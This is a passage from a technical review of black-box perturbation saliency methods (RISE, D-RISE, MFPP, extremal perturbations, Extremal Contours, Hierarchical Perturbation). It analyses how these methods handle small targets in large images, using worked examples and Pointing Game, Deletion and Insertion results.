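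| Network | Deletion, SLICO | Deletion, Segment Anything | Insertion, SLICO | Insertion, Segment Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.093 | 0.191 | 0.744 | 0.715 |
| ImageBind | 0.128 | 0.221 | 0.746 | 0.734 |
| LanguageBind | 0.064 | 0.223 | 0.606 | 0.669 |

Deletion was clearly worse (higher) with Segment Anything for all three networks. Insertion was slightly worse for two of them and better for LanguageBind. Chen and colleagues think that some of the Segment Anything regions were too large and included areas that lowered the score. That is plausible, and it suggests that regions that are meaningful to people aren't necessarily better for explaining a classifier. However, the number of regions from Segment Anything varies from image to image, so the comparison changes their number, size and shape together and is only indirect evidence about the effect of their number.

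### Other ways to score the same regions

Two methods replace the weighted average of RISE with other statistics. Sobol attribution estimates how much of the variation in the score comes from each cell of the mask. HSIC (Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion) attribution measures how strongly the score statistically depends on each cell. These statistics can capture effects that a linear model misses, but they still assign one value to each cell. Chen and colleagues note that grid size affects the results of both RISE and HSIC, and that overly large cells give too little detail.

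The trade-off with computation is also the same. When Danese and colleagues limited Sobol to roughly as many forward passes as their own method used, they ran it on grids from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 cells. On an image 8,192 pixels wide, each cell of a 3 × 3 grid is about 2,730 pixels wide.

LIMA builds a ranking one region at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining region with those already chosen and keeps the one that most improves a combined objective. This objective rewards subsets that preserve the target's features and whose removal destroys them, and also accounts for the network's confidence and for overlap between regions. To save time, LIMA also fills in the ranking from the bottom by choosing the least useful regions. Because it tests each region alongside others, it can find regions that matter only in combination.

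This search takes many more evaluations as the number of regions grows. A plain version that ranks regions only from the top needs $K(K+1)/2$ evaluations for $K$ regions, or 1,225 for 49. Filling in the ranking from both ends reduces this to 805. With 65,536 regions, the plain version would need about 2.1 billion. Since $K$ grows with $L^2$ if the regions keep their size in pixels, the number of evaluations grows with $L^4$. The search remains practical with 49 regions, but LIMA can't separate a fork from the rest of its superpixel.

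### Random masks for object detectors

An object detector outputs many boxes, each with a position and a set of class probabilities, so there is no single score with which to weight a mask. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this with D-RISE. It uses the masks from RISE and compares the box that needs explaining, $t$, with every box $j$ that the detector proposes for the masked image. The similarity of two boxes is

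$$\text{sim}(t, j) = \text{IoU}(t, j) \times \cos(P_t, P_j) \times O_j.$$

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cosine compares their class probabilities $P$, and $O_j$, for detectors that report it, is the confidence that box $j$ contains any object. The mask's weight is the highest similarity among the proposed boxes. One set of masked images can explain all the detections in a photograph. With 5,000 masks, this took about 70 seconds for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN.

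D-RISE normally uses a 16 × 16 grid, finer than the 7 × 7 grid of RISE. On an image 640 pixels wide, each cell is 40 pixels wide. For some examples, Petsiuk and colleagues used a 30 × 30 grid, whose cells would be about 21 pixels wide on the same image. They report that these maps have more "speckles", because a finer grid needs more masks for a good estimate. They chose both settings by balancing computation against the maps' visual quality.

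The similarity measure may also add noise to the weights for small objects. If a mask shifts the predicted box 4 pixels sideways, IoU falls to 0.60 for a box 16 pixels wide but only to 0.94 for one 128 pixels wide.

Petsiuk and colleagues report the Pointing Game, Deletion and Insertion only as averages over all detections, so their scores don't show how well D-RISE works on small objects. They divide snowboard detections into three groups by area and show the average map for each. But they first resize all the objects to a common size, and averaging over many detections removes much of the noise that would appear in a single map.

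One experiment by Petsiuk and colleagues comes closer to testing whether D-RISE can find small evidence. They added a small coloured dot to one corner of the box around every fire hydrant in the training photographs, trained a detector on them and then moved the dot in new photographs. In one of these, the detector reported a fire hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map correctly marked the dot as the cause. D-RISE can therefore find evidence much smaller than the detected object, at least when the evidence is a single conspicuous mark. They show this in a few examples and don't measure how often it works.

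## Combining several mask sizes, or optimising the mask's area

Perturbation-based methods can avoid committing to a single region size by using regions of several sizes and merging the results. They can also drop fixed regions and use an optimisation algorithm to shape the mask. Neither approach searches from large regions to small ones.

### Random masks from five segmentations

MFPP (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid), introduced by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), is a variant of RISE that replaces the grid cells with superpixels of several sizes. It segments the image five times, into about 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 superpixels. For each segmentation, it draws random masks that turn some of the superpixels black. It then follows RISE, taking a single score-weighted average over the masks from all five segmentations.

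The earlier classifier, which scores 1 only when the whole target is visible, illustrates the trade-off in combining segmentations. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel target covers about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 superpixels in the five segmentations. The gap between target and background is 0.5 in the coarsest and 0.000015 in the finest. If each segmentation gets the same number of masks, the combined gap is 0.16, which is about a third of the gap from the coarsest alone but about 10,000 times the gap from the finest alone.

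An 8-pixel target fits in one superpixel at every level, so its gap is always 0.5. A background pixel that shares only the largest superpixel with the target gets a fifth of that, so the target stands out sharply with a faint halo around it.

These figures depend on how many masks each segmentation gets. The formula in *MFPP* seems to give each segmentation as many masks as it has superpixels, but that would make 1,550 masks in total, and Yang and colleagues used 4,000 or 20,000. If they divided those masks in proportion to the number of superpixels, the combined gap for the 32-pixel target would fall to 0.04, because more than half the masks would come from the finest segmentation.

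Yang and colleagues tested MFPP with the Pointing Game on the photo datasets PASCAL VOC and COCO. The table gives the percentage of hits. RISE used its usual 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| RISE | 86.4 | 86.6 | 51.1 | 54.4 |
| MFPP, 4,000 masks | 86.1 | 88.7 | 50.6 | 54.5 |
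| MFPP, 20,000 masks | 87.0 | 89.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.0 | 57.0 |

MFPP did slightly worse than RISE on VGG16 when both used the same number of masks. On ResNet-50, with half as many masks as RISE, it did 2.1 points better on VOC but no better on COCO. The larger version of MFPP beat RISE in every comparison, but some of that gain may come from its extra masks. This version took 33 seconds per VOC photograph on ResNet-50, compared with 13.5 for RISE.

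These averages are weak evidence about small targets, because pointing at the centre of the photograph already scores 69.6% on VOC and Yang and colleagues don't divide the results by object size. Accuracy rose and then fell as they added segmentations. Perhaps the extra segmentations added sizes that suited few objects and left fewer masks for the useful sizes.

MFPP is still a fixed-resolution method. In an image 8,192 pixels wide, the superpixels of its finest segmentation average about 290 pixels across, so a target 16 pixels across covers about 1/330 of a superpixel's area.

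### Merging scores from different sizes

Running occlusion with several window sizes requires comparing one region's score drop with another's. MFPP avoids this comparison because each of its masks hides many regions.

Suppose that a fridge 64 pixels wide adds 4.0 to the score and a fork 8 pixels wide adds 1.0, with the evidence spread evenly over each object. Someone runs occlusion with non-overlapping windows of 64, 32, 16 and 8 pixels. The fridge exactly fills one of the largest windows and the fork one of the smallest. A patch of wall lies in the same 64-pixel window as the fork but in different smaller windows. Four merging rules give these pixel scores:

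| Rule | Fridge | Fork | Wall near the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest drop per hidden pixel, × 1,000 | 0.98 | 15.6 | 0.24 |
| Sum of drops over all four sizes | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of drops, smaller windows only around the fork | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Raw drops favour large regions. The 64-pixel window around the fork causes the same drop as the 8-pixel window, so the map gives the wall the same score as the fork.

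Dividing by area separates them, but the fork then scores 16 times as much as the fridge. The division also magnifies noise from small windows. If the edges of an 8-pixel grey square shift the score by 0.05, an empty patch of floor gets 0.78 on the table's scale, nearly as much as the fridge.

Plain summation works fairly well here as long as every pixel is masked at all four sizes. But if only the area around the fork gets the smaller windows, the fork's single unit of evidence is counted four times, and the fork scores the same as the fridge. Hierarchical methods such as HiPe and the quadtree method of Danese and colleagues refine only some regions, so they need a rule that accounts for this uneven counting.

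Other methods combine sizes. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) fuses maps from coarse to fine segmentations. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) adds up, for each pixel, the contributions of the different-sized shapes that contain it.

XRAI avoids part of the problem by scoring pixels before it looks at regions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, first compute integrated gradients, which add up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. They then segment the image six times at different granularities and build up a selected area $M$ one segment at a time. At each step they add the segment $S$ with the highest average attribution $A_i$ over its new pixels:

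$$g_S = \frac{1}{|S \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in S \setminus M} A_i.$$

In XRAI, each pixel keeps the same attribution whichever segments contain it, so the method doesn't count evidence twice when segments overlap. It still divides by area, so it would mark the fork before the fridge. It also ignores segments under 20 pixels in area and widens the others by 5 pixels to include their edges, which blurs the outline of very small targets. XRAI needs gradients, so it isn't a black-box method.

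### Keeping the sizes apart

In *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) present the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM), which doesn't have to merge mask sizes. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a coarse version plus layers of detail at increasingly fine scales. Each number, or coefficient, belongs to one place and one scale. WCAM masks groups of coefficients instead of pixels, converts the result back into an image and runs the classifier on it. In a photograph of a fox, they found that fine detail and larger outlines both mattered at the ear, but only the overall shape mattered at the hind leg.

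These scales describe the detail that the classifier uses, not the size of the target. A classifier might recognise a large fox by the texture of its fur. Position also becomes less precise at coarser scales. WCAM lays a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the transform, so in an image 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 16 pixels of the photograph at the finest scale, 32 at the next and 64 at the one after.

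Kasmi and colleagues tested WCAM on 100 photographs with µ-Fidelity, the correlation between the importance a map gives to a set of features and the drop in the network's score when those features are removed. Across four networks, WCAM scored from 0.105 to 0.197, and Sobol attribution on pixels scored from −0.036 to 0.108. WCAM's advantage depended on keeping the scales separate, because its scores fell to between −0.037 and 0.020 when they were collapsed into a single saliency map. A map that simply ranked coarse coefficients above fine ones could also score well, since removing coarse coefficients damages large parts of the image.

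WCAM is expensive too. With $K$ cells and $N$ samples it takes $N(K+2)$ forward passes. With 784 cells, even eight samples would need 6,288.

### Charging for area

Optimisation methods search for a mask directly. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the classifier's score. For a mask $m$, the objective is

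$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u (1-m(u)) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert^{\beta} \;+\; f(x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the image with its hidden parts blurred. The first term charges for hidden area and the second for abrupt changes in the mask. The third is the score that remains, which Fong and Vedaldi average over small random shifts of the image. They call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, the optimiser instead looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred.

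The area charge works much like division by area. In the additive model, hiding a region of area $A$ pays only if

$$\Delta > \lambda_1 A, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \Delta / A > \lambda_1.$$

The fork's evidence is 0.0156 per pixel and the fridge's is 0.00098. If we ignore smoothness, the mask hides both objects at $\lambda_1 = 0.0005$, only the fork at 0.005, and neither at 0.02. The user no longer chooses a window size, but $\lambda_1$ still determines which objects the mask hides.

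In practice, people tune such weights by trial and error. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained a second network to produce the masks and searched for weights separately for each version of the objective. Across six simple versions, the average mask value ranged from 11% to 61% on the same set of photographs. A mask's size can therefore depend as much on the objective and its settings as on the size of the target.

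The smoothness term discourages odd patterns that fool the network, which an optimiser may find when it can change every pixel freely. In one example, Fong and Vedaldi's mask had sharp artefacts in the sky instead of covering the pole that the classifier had recognised. For the same reason, they optimise a grid of only 28 by 28 values, enlarge it by a factor of eight and blur it with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 5 pixels.

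These precautions limit how small a target the mask can isolate. If one cell of the grid becomes an 8-pixel square, the blur leaves its centre only 33% hidden. Hiding the centre of the fork almost completely takes a block of about three by three cells, 24 pixels wide. In an image 8,192 pixels wide, a single cell of the same grid would be 293 pixels wide.

The mask can also be much smaller than the object. Fong and Vedaldi found that hiding the face of a Pekinese or the upper half of a truck was enough to suppress the class score. Once the score is near zero, hiding more of the object increases the area penalty but barely lowers the score.

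### Fixing the area instead

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that the three terms of the earlier objective have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different weights. They fix the area instead. For each area fraction $a$, they find the smooth mask that keeps the output highest, and then take the smallest area that reaches a chosen output $f_0$:

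$$m_a = \arg\max_{\text{area}(m)=a} f(x_m), \qquad a^* = \min\{a : f(x_{m_a}) \ge f_0\}.$$

To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. They also replace the ordinary blur with an operation that keeps a selected grid point at its full value, which removes the dilution just described.

The search for $a^*$ covers only areas listed in advance. For most of their illustrations, Fong and colleagues used 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. In a 224-pixel image, 5% is the area of a square 50 pixels wide. The mask has to preserve that much even if the target is only 16 pixels wide, in which case about nine-tenths of the preserved area shows something else. For the Pointing Game, they started at 2.5% for VOC and at 1.8% for COCO, because COCO has smaller objects. This adjustment is sensible, but it relies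 on knowing the target size in advance, which a scale-invariant method shouldn't need.

Extremal perturbations scored 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than RISE in the four Pointing Game comparisons by Fong and colleagues. On a harder subset of the photographs, the lead was smaller in all four and disappeared for ResNet-50 on VOC (78.7% against 78.8%). In all four comparisons by Yang and colleagues, extremal perturbations scored within about a point of the larger version of MFPP, so neither remedy has a clear lead on average.

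### One large object and one small one

In the earlier example of the fridge and the fork, a mask with an area of 5% can preserve 2,509 pixels. If the evidence is still additive and the mask can take any shape, it should include the whole fork and about 60% of the fridge, since the fork has more evidence per pixel.

The smoothness setting can reverse this. Yang and colleagues list 21 pixels as the method's default kernel width. Suppose the smallest patch a mask can preserve is a disc of that radius, which covers about 1,385 pixels. Preserving the fork then gains 1.0, while preserving the same area of the fridge gains 1.35. At 5% the mask therefore omits the fork, and at 10% it has room for the fork and most of the fridge.

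Turning masks into a saliency map can again favour the large object. For the Pointing Game, Fong and colleagues add up the masks for four areas and blur the sum with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side. In a mask with a 30-pixel patch and a 64-pixel patch, this blur lowers the small patch's peak to 0.30 and the large patch's peak to 0.79.

If the objects are interchangeable, the result depends on whether the mask plays the preservation game or the deletion game. For example, if a photograph shows one dog 64 pixels wide and another 16 pixels wide, either of which is enough for the full "dog" score, the smallest region that preserves the score contains only the small dog, while the deletion game has to hide both. Yang and colleagues observed that extremal perturbations missed some of the fish in a photograph of several small goldfish, perhaps for the same reason, since a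 few fish may be enough for the label.

### Contours that adjust their own area

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso et al., 2025) replaces the grid of mask values with one closed curve. A Fourier series gives the curve's distance from its centre in each direction, so 13 numbers describe the whole mask. The optimiser adjusts the curve so that the network's embedding (internal representation) of the preserved region resembles its embedding of the full image, while its embedding of the rest of the image does not.

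The weight on area, $\lambda_a$, adjusts during the search. If $c$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the preserved region and the full image,

$$\lambda_a = \min\left(5, \frac{1}{1-c}\right).$$

The penalty for area is therefore mild while the region preserves little, at 1 for $c = 0$, and reaches its maximum of 5 at $c = 0.8$. This removes the need to list areas or tune a weight for each dataset. Size still has a lower limit, because the curve's radius must be at least a twentieth of the image's width. In a 224-pixel image, the smallest contour is about 22 pixels across and covers six times the area of the 8-pixel fork.

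Karimzadeh and colleagues compared the method with extremal perturbations on 100 photographs from COCO and 100 from ImageNet. They used a standard ResNet-50 and DINO, a network trained without labels. The table gives the share of each map's positive score that falls inside the annotated object, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Photographs and network | Extremal Contours | Extremal perturbations |
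|---|---|---|
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.602 (0.537–0.666) | 0.514 (0.443–0.585) |
| COCO, DINO | 0.652 (0.586–0.718) | 0.538 (0.469–0.608) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.779 (0.706–0.852) | 0.806 (0.738–0.874) |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.814 (0.745–0.883) | 0.758 (0.683–0.833) |

The contours did better in three of the four comparisons, though all the intervals overlap. A mask can score well on this measure by staying inside the object, even if it covers little of it, and the study doesn't separate large objects from small ones.

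The evidence on faithfulness to the model is weaker. The paper claims positive faithfulness correlations on DINO and gives 0.045 in its main results, but its appendix gives −0.033 for the same test, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051.

A single contour suits a photograph with one main object. For several objects, Karimzadeh and colleagues optimise two or four contours together, but the user must choose the number beforehand, and in one of their examples four contours failed to cover the salient objects. They also say that the method favours round shapes and captures elongated objects poorly even with several contours, so a fork would be difficult because of its shape as well as its size.

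### Optimisation without gradients

Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic, and Yang and colleagues classify it the same way. Its objective uses only the model's input and output, but the optimiser finds the mask by gradient descent, which normally requires access to the network's internals. Karimzadeh and colleagues also describe their contours as model-agnostic, although their method uses gradients and embeddings.

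Someone with only black-box access could estimate the gradients by changing one mask value at a time. For the 28-by-28 grid, that takes 785 forward passes per step, or 235,500 for the 300 steps that Fong and Vedaldi use. The contour has far fewer values. With 14 masks per step, two forward passes per mask and about 1,000 steps, the contour method would need about 28,000 passes, not many more than the larger version of MFPP. It would also need an objective based on the output score instead of embeddings, and the estimated gradients might be too noisy for the search to converge.

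## Hierarchical Perturbation and coarse-to-fine occlusion

When the size of the target is unknown, occlusion can start with large windows and use smaller ones only where the large ones lowered the score. Most of the image never needs small windows, which saves most of the forward passes a fine map would otherwise take. *HihO* (Monroe, Skidmore and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for medical images, as a technique light enough for networked devices with little computing power. The paper reports that hierarchical occlusion can produce a map about a thousand times faster than ordinary occlusion.

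Cooper and colleagues released the first version of Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) in February 2021. They present it as an extension of occlusion and RISE that works with any model and image size.

### The algorithm

HiPe builds up a saliency map $E$, which starts at zero for every pixel. For a square image of side $L$, it works like this:

1. Divide the image into $d \times d$ cells, where $d$ starts at $\log_2 L$, rounded to a whole number.
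2. List all the blocks of 2 × 2 neighbouring cells. Each block overlaps the next one by half.
3. Keep only the blocks that contain at least one pixel whose value in $E$ reaches a threshold $\theta$.
4. Replace one of these blocks with its own average colour, run the classifier and record the score drop. Restore the block and do the same with the next one.
5. Add each positive drop to $E$ at every pixel of its block, and ignore negative drops.
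6. Double $d$, which halves the side of the cells, and return to step 2. Stop when the cells reach the smallest permitted size.

In symbols, a block has side $w = 2L/d$, and HiPe tests block $Q$ if

$$\max_{u \in Q} E(u) \;\ge\; \theta = \min E + \frac{\max E - \min E}{2}.$$

The threshold is the mid-range of the map, halfway between its lowest and highest values. After testing the block, HiPe updates the map:

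$$E(u) \leftarrow E(u) + \max\bigl(0,\, f(x) - f(x_{\setminus Q})\bigr) \quad \text{for every pixel } u \text{ in } Q.$$

On the first grid, $E$ is zero everywhere, so the threshold is also zero and HiPe tests every block.

Because the blocks overlap, any target no wider than a cell fits completely inside at least one block, wherever it lies. The overlap requires more forward passes, since a grid of 8 × 8 cells has 49 overlapping blocks but only 16 separate ones. It also means HiPe doesn't use a strict quadtree.

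HiPe has no random element, so it produces the same map each time if the classifier is deterministic. The finished map has finer detail where occlusion caused large drops in the classifier's score and keeps the coarse blocks from the early grids elsewhere.

Averaging removes only detail finer than the block, so the inside of a plain fridge door may get almost all of its score from the coarse grids. Cooper and colleagues found that averaging did about 1% better on the Pointing Game than using zeros or a blurred copy. They also tried masks with soft edges, as in RISE, but the results were slightly worse.

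### Details that the paper leaves open

The paper's printed update rule multiplies the score drop by $|M-1|$, but its other equations define $M$ as 1 inside the hidden block, so the rule would add the drop to every pixel except the hidden ones. The method only makes sense if the drop is added to the hidden pixels, as in the version above.

The stopping rule for HiPe leaves the size of the smallest block ambiguous. Cooper and colleagues write that HiPe doubles $d$ and repeats while $d \le L/4$, which is a limit of 64 for an image 256 pixels wide. If HiPe checks the limit after doubling, the last grid has 64 cells per side and the smallest block is 8 pixels wide. If it checks before doubling, there is one more grid, with 128 cells per side and blocks 4 pixels wide. The paper gives 4 × 4 pixels as the smallest region, which fits the second reading.

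The smallest block isn't 4 pixels wide for every image. At $L = 224$, the grids have 8, 16 and 32 cells per side, and the limit is 56. The smallest block is either 14 pixels wide or, with the extra grid, 7. In general, the smallest block is 8 to 16 pixels wide under the first reading and 4 to 8 under the second. Danese and colleagues ran HiPe on images until the regions were 4 to 8 pixels wide, which agrees with the second reading, but they chose that stopping size to match their own method.

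HiPe also stops early if no block reaches the threshold, but this should never happen because the highest value in the map is always at or above the mid-range. If no block on the first grid lowers the score, $E$ and the threshold stay at zero, and every block on the next grid passes. HiPe then becomes exhaustive occlusion at every size. Exact zeros are unlikely because a real classifier's output nearly always shifts a little, but the search may then follow a very small, meaningless drop.

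HiPe can also miss important objects at the borders of the image. A cell in the middle belongs to four blocks, a cell along an edge to two and a corner cell to one. Suppose a photograph has two equally important small objects, one inside a central cell and the other inside a corner cell, and that hiding either lowers the score by 1. On the first grid, the central cell collects 4 and the corner cell 1. The corner cell is below the threshold of 2, so HiPe stops examining it. An implementation could avoid this by adding narrower blocks along the edges, but the paper doesn't mention any.

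Some image sizes also don't divide evenly into cells. At $L = 224$, 64 cells per side would each be 3.5 pixels wide. Rounding down leaves a strip that no block covers, and rounding up makes the last blocks run off the image. For images that aren't square, HiPe derives $d$ from the shorter side, and Cooper and colleagues note that very elongated images would need an adjustment.

### Counting the blocks in a 256-pixel image

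When $L = 256$, the first grid has 8 × 8 cells, each 32 pixels wide, which gives 49 possible blocks, each 64 pixels wide. The next three grids have 225, 961 and 3,969 possible blocks. The target determines how many of these blocks HiPe tests.

Take the earlier additive model again, in which the score is the visible fraction of the target, and place a 4-pixel target in the exact centre. One block on the first grid contains the whole target and causes a drop of 1. Four blocks contain half of it and cause drops of 0.5, and another four contain a quarter and cause drops of 0.25. Each of the four central cells belongs to one block that contains the whole target, two that contain half and one that contains a quarter, so it collects

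$$1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25.$$

No other cell exceeds 0.75. The threshold is 1.125, so only the central 64 × 64 pixel area passes. HiPe then tests the 25 blocks, out of 225 on the second grid, that overlap this area.

The table continues the count and adds two larger central targets. It leaves out the one pass on the untouched image.

| Block side | Possible blocks | Tested, 4-pixel target | Tested, 32-pixel target | Tested, 128-pixel target |
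|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 32 | 225 | 25 | 25 | 81 |
| 16 | 961 | 81 | 81 | 289 |
| 8 | 3,969 | 81 | 225 | 1,089 |
| **Total** | **5,204** | **236** | **380** | **1,508** |
| 4 (if HiPe uses the extra grid) | 16,129 | 289 | 833 | 4,225 |

For the smallest target, HiPe tests fewer than 5% of the possible blocks on the first four grids. For the largest, which covers a quarter of the image, it tests 29%. The whole of this larger target stays above the threshold on each grid, so the number of tests roughly quadruples from one grid to the next. Most of these tests add little to the map, because a coarse grid already shows where a 128-pixel target is.

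HiPe's reduction in tests depends on the method it is compared with. Sliding an 8-pixel window across the image one pixel at a time takes 62,001 tests, about 260 times as many as HiPe's 236. Testing all 3,969 of the 8-pixel blocks takes about 17 times as many as HiPe. The thousandfold speed-up that Monroe and colleagues report must also depend on the window and stride of the ordinary occlusion they compared HiPe with.

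### Why the search narrows slowly

The selected area doesn't shrink on every grid, because $E$ keeps the drops from all earlier grids. With the 4-pixel target, the central 32 × 32 pixels have a value of 4.5 after the second grid. The pixels around them, out to the edge of the 64-pixel area, have at least 2.5, mostly from the first grid. The new threshold is 2.25, so all the pixels in the area pass again and the third grid covers the same area as the second.

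In this model, the selected area around a tiny target shrinks only on every other grid, so the number of tests per grid goes 25, 81, 81, 289, 289, 1,089 and so on. Doubling the image's side length $L$ adds about one grid, so the total number of tests grows roughly in proportion to $L$. This is much slower than the $L^2$ growth of exhaustive occlusion, but the total still rises with image size even when there is only one small target.

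If HiPe compared only the drops from the latest grid, each new grid would need just 25 tests. But keeping the drops from coarser grids may make a misleading drop on one grid less likely to exclude the right area.

### Mid-range or mean

Cooper and colleagues considered using the mean of the map as the threshold instead of the mid-range. When the target is small, most of the map is close to zero, so the mean is too, and even faint scores reach it. The mid-range is always at least half the highest score, however much empty background surrounds the target.

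In the example with the 4-pixel target, the mean after the first grid is 0.25 and the mid-range is 1.125. Sixteen cells reach the mean, but only four reach the mid-range. With the mean as its threshold, HiPe would test 81 blocks on the second grid instead of 25.

The difference shrinks as the target grows, because a larger target raises the mean. If nearly the whole image is salient, the mean can exceed the mid-range.

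Cooper and colleagues chose the mid-range as the threshold because it is sensitive to outliers, which narrows the search quickly. The same sensitivity can exclude a second object with a smaller score drop. They also wanted to avoid a fixed threshold, which would need tuning for each dataset, and a threshold set by hand for each photograph, which would make maps hard to compare.

### The score of a small target and a large one

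HiPe adds up raw drops from blocks of different sizes, uses the small blocks only in some places, and doesn't correct for the resulting uneven counting. This uneven counting gave a fork and a fridge the same score in the earlier comparison of merging rules.

The 4-pixel and the 128-pixel targets each account for the whole score of their image. After four grids, the highest value in the map is

$$4 \times 2.25 = 9.0$$

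for the small target and

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.33$$

for the large one. The small target always fits completely inside a block, so hiding that block removes all the evidence on every grid. Each block on a fine grid removes only a small part of the large target.

The two targets are equally important by total drop, but the small one is 1,024 times as important by drop per pixel. HiPe's ratio of about 6.8 matches neither measure. It also depends on the number of grids, so adding a grid would raise it even with the same model. A HiPe map can therefore show where targets of different sizes are, but its colours don't reliably show which target the output depends on more.

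### Large images start with large blocks

HiPe bases its first block size on the size of the image, not the target. The first blocks are 64 pixels wide when $L = 256$, about 205 when $L = 1{,}024$ and about 1,260 when $L = 8{,}192$. Because the number of blocks per side grows only in proportion to $\log_2 L$, HiPe's first grid is close to ordinary occlusion with a fixed number of windows.

At $L = 8{,}192$, a 16-pixel target fills about 1/6,200 of a first block. In the additive model this does no harm, because hiding the block still removes the whole target. A real classifier may respond more to the loss of the rest of the block, or to the large flat patch that replaces it, than to the loss of the target. This may partly explain why Danese and colleagues later found that HiPe, with a cap on its forward passes, missed small targets in very large images.

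The claim that HiPe works "regardless of scale" therefore applies mainly to refinement. Users don't have to guess the target's size, but HiPe can refine only areas that have already stood out on a coarse grid. Cooper and colleagues say that HiPe "largely removes" the need to choose parameters by trial and error, which seems fair. The starting grid, threshold, baseline and smallest block are still choices, but fixed rules determine most of them.

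### Results on synthetic targets

Cooper and colleagues tested HiPe on artificial images of 256 by 256 pixels with a blurred spot in the centre, either 4 or 32 pixels in diameter. They replaced the classifier with a function that adds up all the pixel values. They compared HiPe, with each of the two thresholds, to RISE with 8,000 masks.

They report that the mid-range and mean thresholds gave similar maps, but that the mid-range needed far fewer masks. They also judged HiPe's maps better than RISE's at both sizes. The additive calculation above suggests a similar saving, with 236 and 380 tests for square targets of the same widths, or 525 and 1,213 if HiPe uses the extra grid.

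This demonstration can't have used HiPe's usual baseline, which replaces a block with its own average. That leaves the sum of the block's pixels unchanged, so the output would never fall and the map would stay blank. Setting the hidden pixels to zero would make the output drop in the right places.

A sum is also the easiest kind of model for a coarse-to-fine search, because occluding any block that contains part of the spot lowers the output, and nothing else in the image can cancel that drop. The test shows that HiPe can find spots of both sizes when the model responds this way. That is necessary for the claim, but the test doesn't show how often trained networks respond this way.

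### Results on photographs

Cooper and colleagues ran the Pointing Game with a ResNet-50 on COCO and PASCAL VOC, the photo datasets used for the earlier methods. The table gives the percentage of hits. Cooper and colleagues classify the first three methods as black-box.

| Method | COCO, all | COCO, difficult | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | Seconds per COCO photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 54.6 | 49.6 | 85.6 | 75.1 | 0.94 |
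| RISE | 55.6 | – | 88.9 | – | 25.87 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 73.4 | 53.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 57.3 | 52.3 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 0.03 |

On 1,000 randomly chosen COCO samples, HiPe was about 27 times faster than RISE. RISE used 8,000 masks and took about 3.2 milliseconds per mask. If each of HiPe's forward passes took as long, its 0.94-second run time would allow for about 290 of them.

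On the full datasets, HiPe was less accurate than both RISE and extremal perturbations, by about 1 point on COCO and 0.7 to 3.3 points on VOC. On the difficult photographs, it beat extremal perturbations by 2.7 points on COCO and 1.7 on VOC. RISE has no score there because Cooper and colleagues copied its results from the original RISE paper, which didn't test that subset.

HiPe's advantage on difficult photographs depends on which published figures you use. HiPe scores 75.1% on the harder VOC subset in the table, but the paper that introduced extremal perturbations reports almost 79% for both that method and RISE. It isn't clear why the table's figure for extremal perturbations is more than 5 points lower, but differences in the evaluation set-up could easily change scores by more than the gap between the methods.

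The researchers who devised the Pointing Game put a photograph in the difficult subset if the target category covers less than a quarter of it and at least one other category is present. The target isn't necessarily small, since it could still be 110 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide. A method might do well on this subset because it finds smaller objects or because it separates the target from other objects, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

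Results on the Deletion and Insertion metrics are mixed, again using 1,000 random samples per dataset. Lower Deletion scores and higher Insertion scores are better.

| Method | COCO, Deletion | COCO, Insertion | VOC, Deletion | VOC, Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| RISE | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

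HiPe had the best Insertion score on COCO and tied with Grad-CAM on VOC, but RISE scored better than HiPe on Deletion for both datasets. Cooper and colleagues attribute the lower Insertion scores of RISE to its random masks. The random masks alone can't explain the results, since they should also have hurt RISE on Deletion.

As run here, neither test is sensitive to small targets. Each step removes or restores 1% of the pixels, which is about 500 pixels in a 224×224 image. A 16×16 target has 256 pixels, so the first step can remove or restore all of it. A map that marks the target exactly may then score the same as one that marks an area twice as large.

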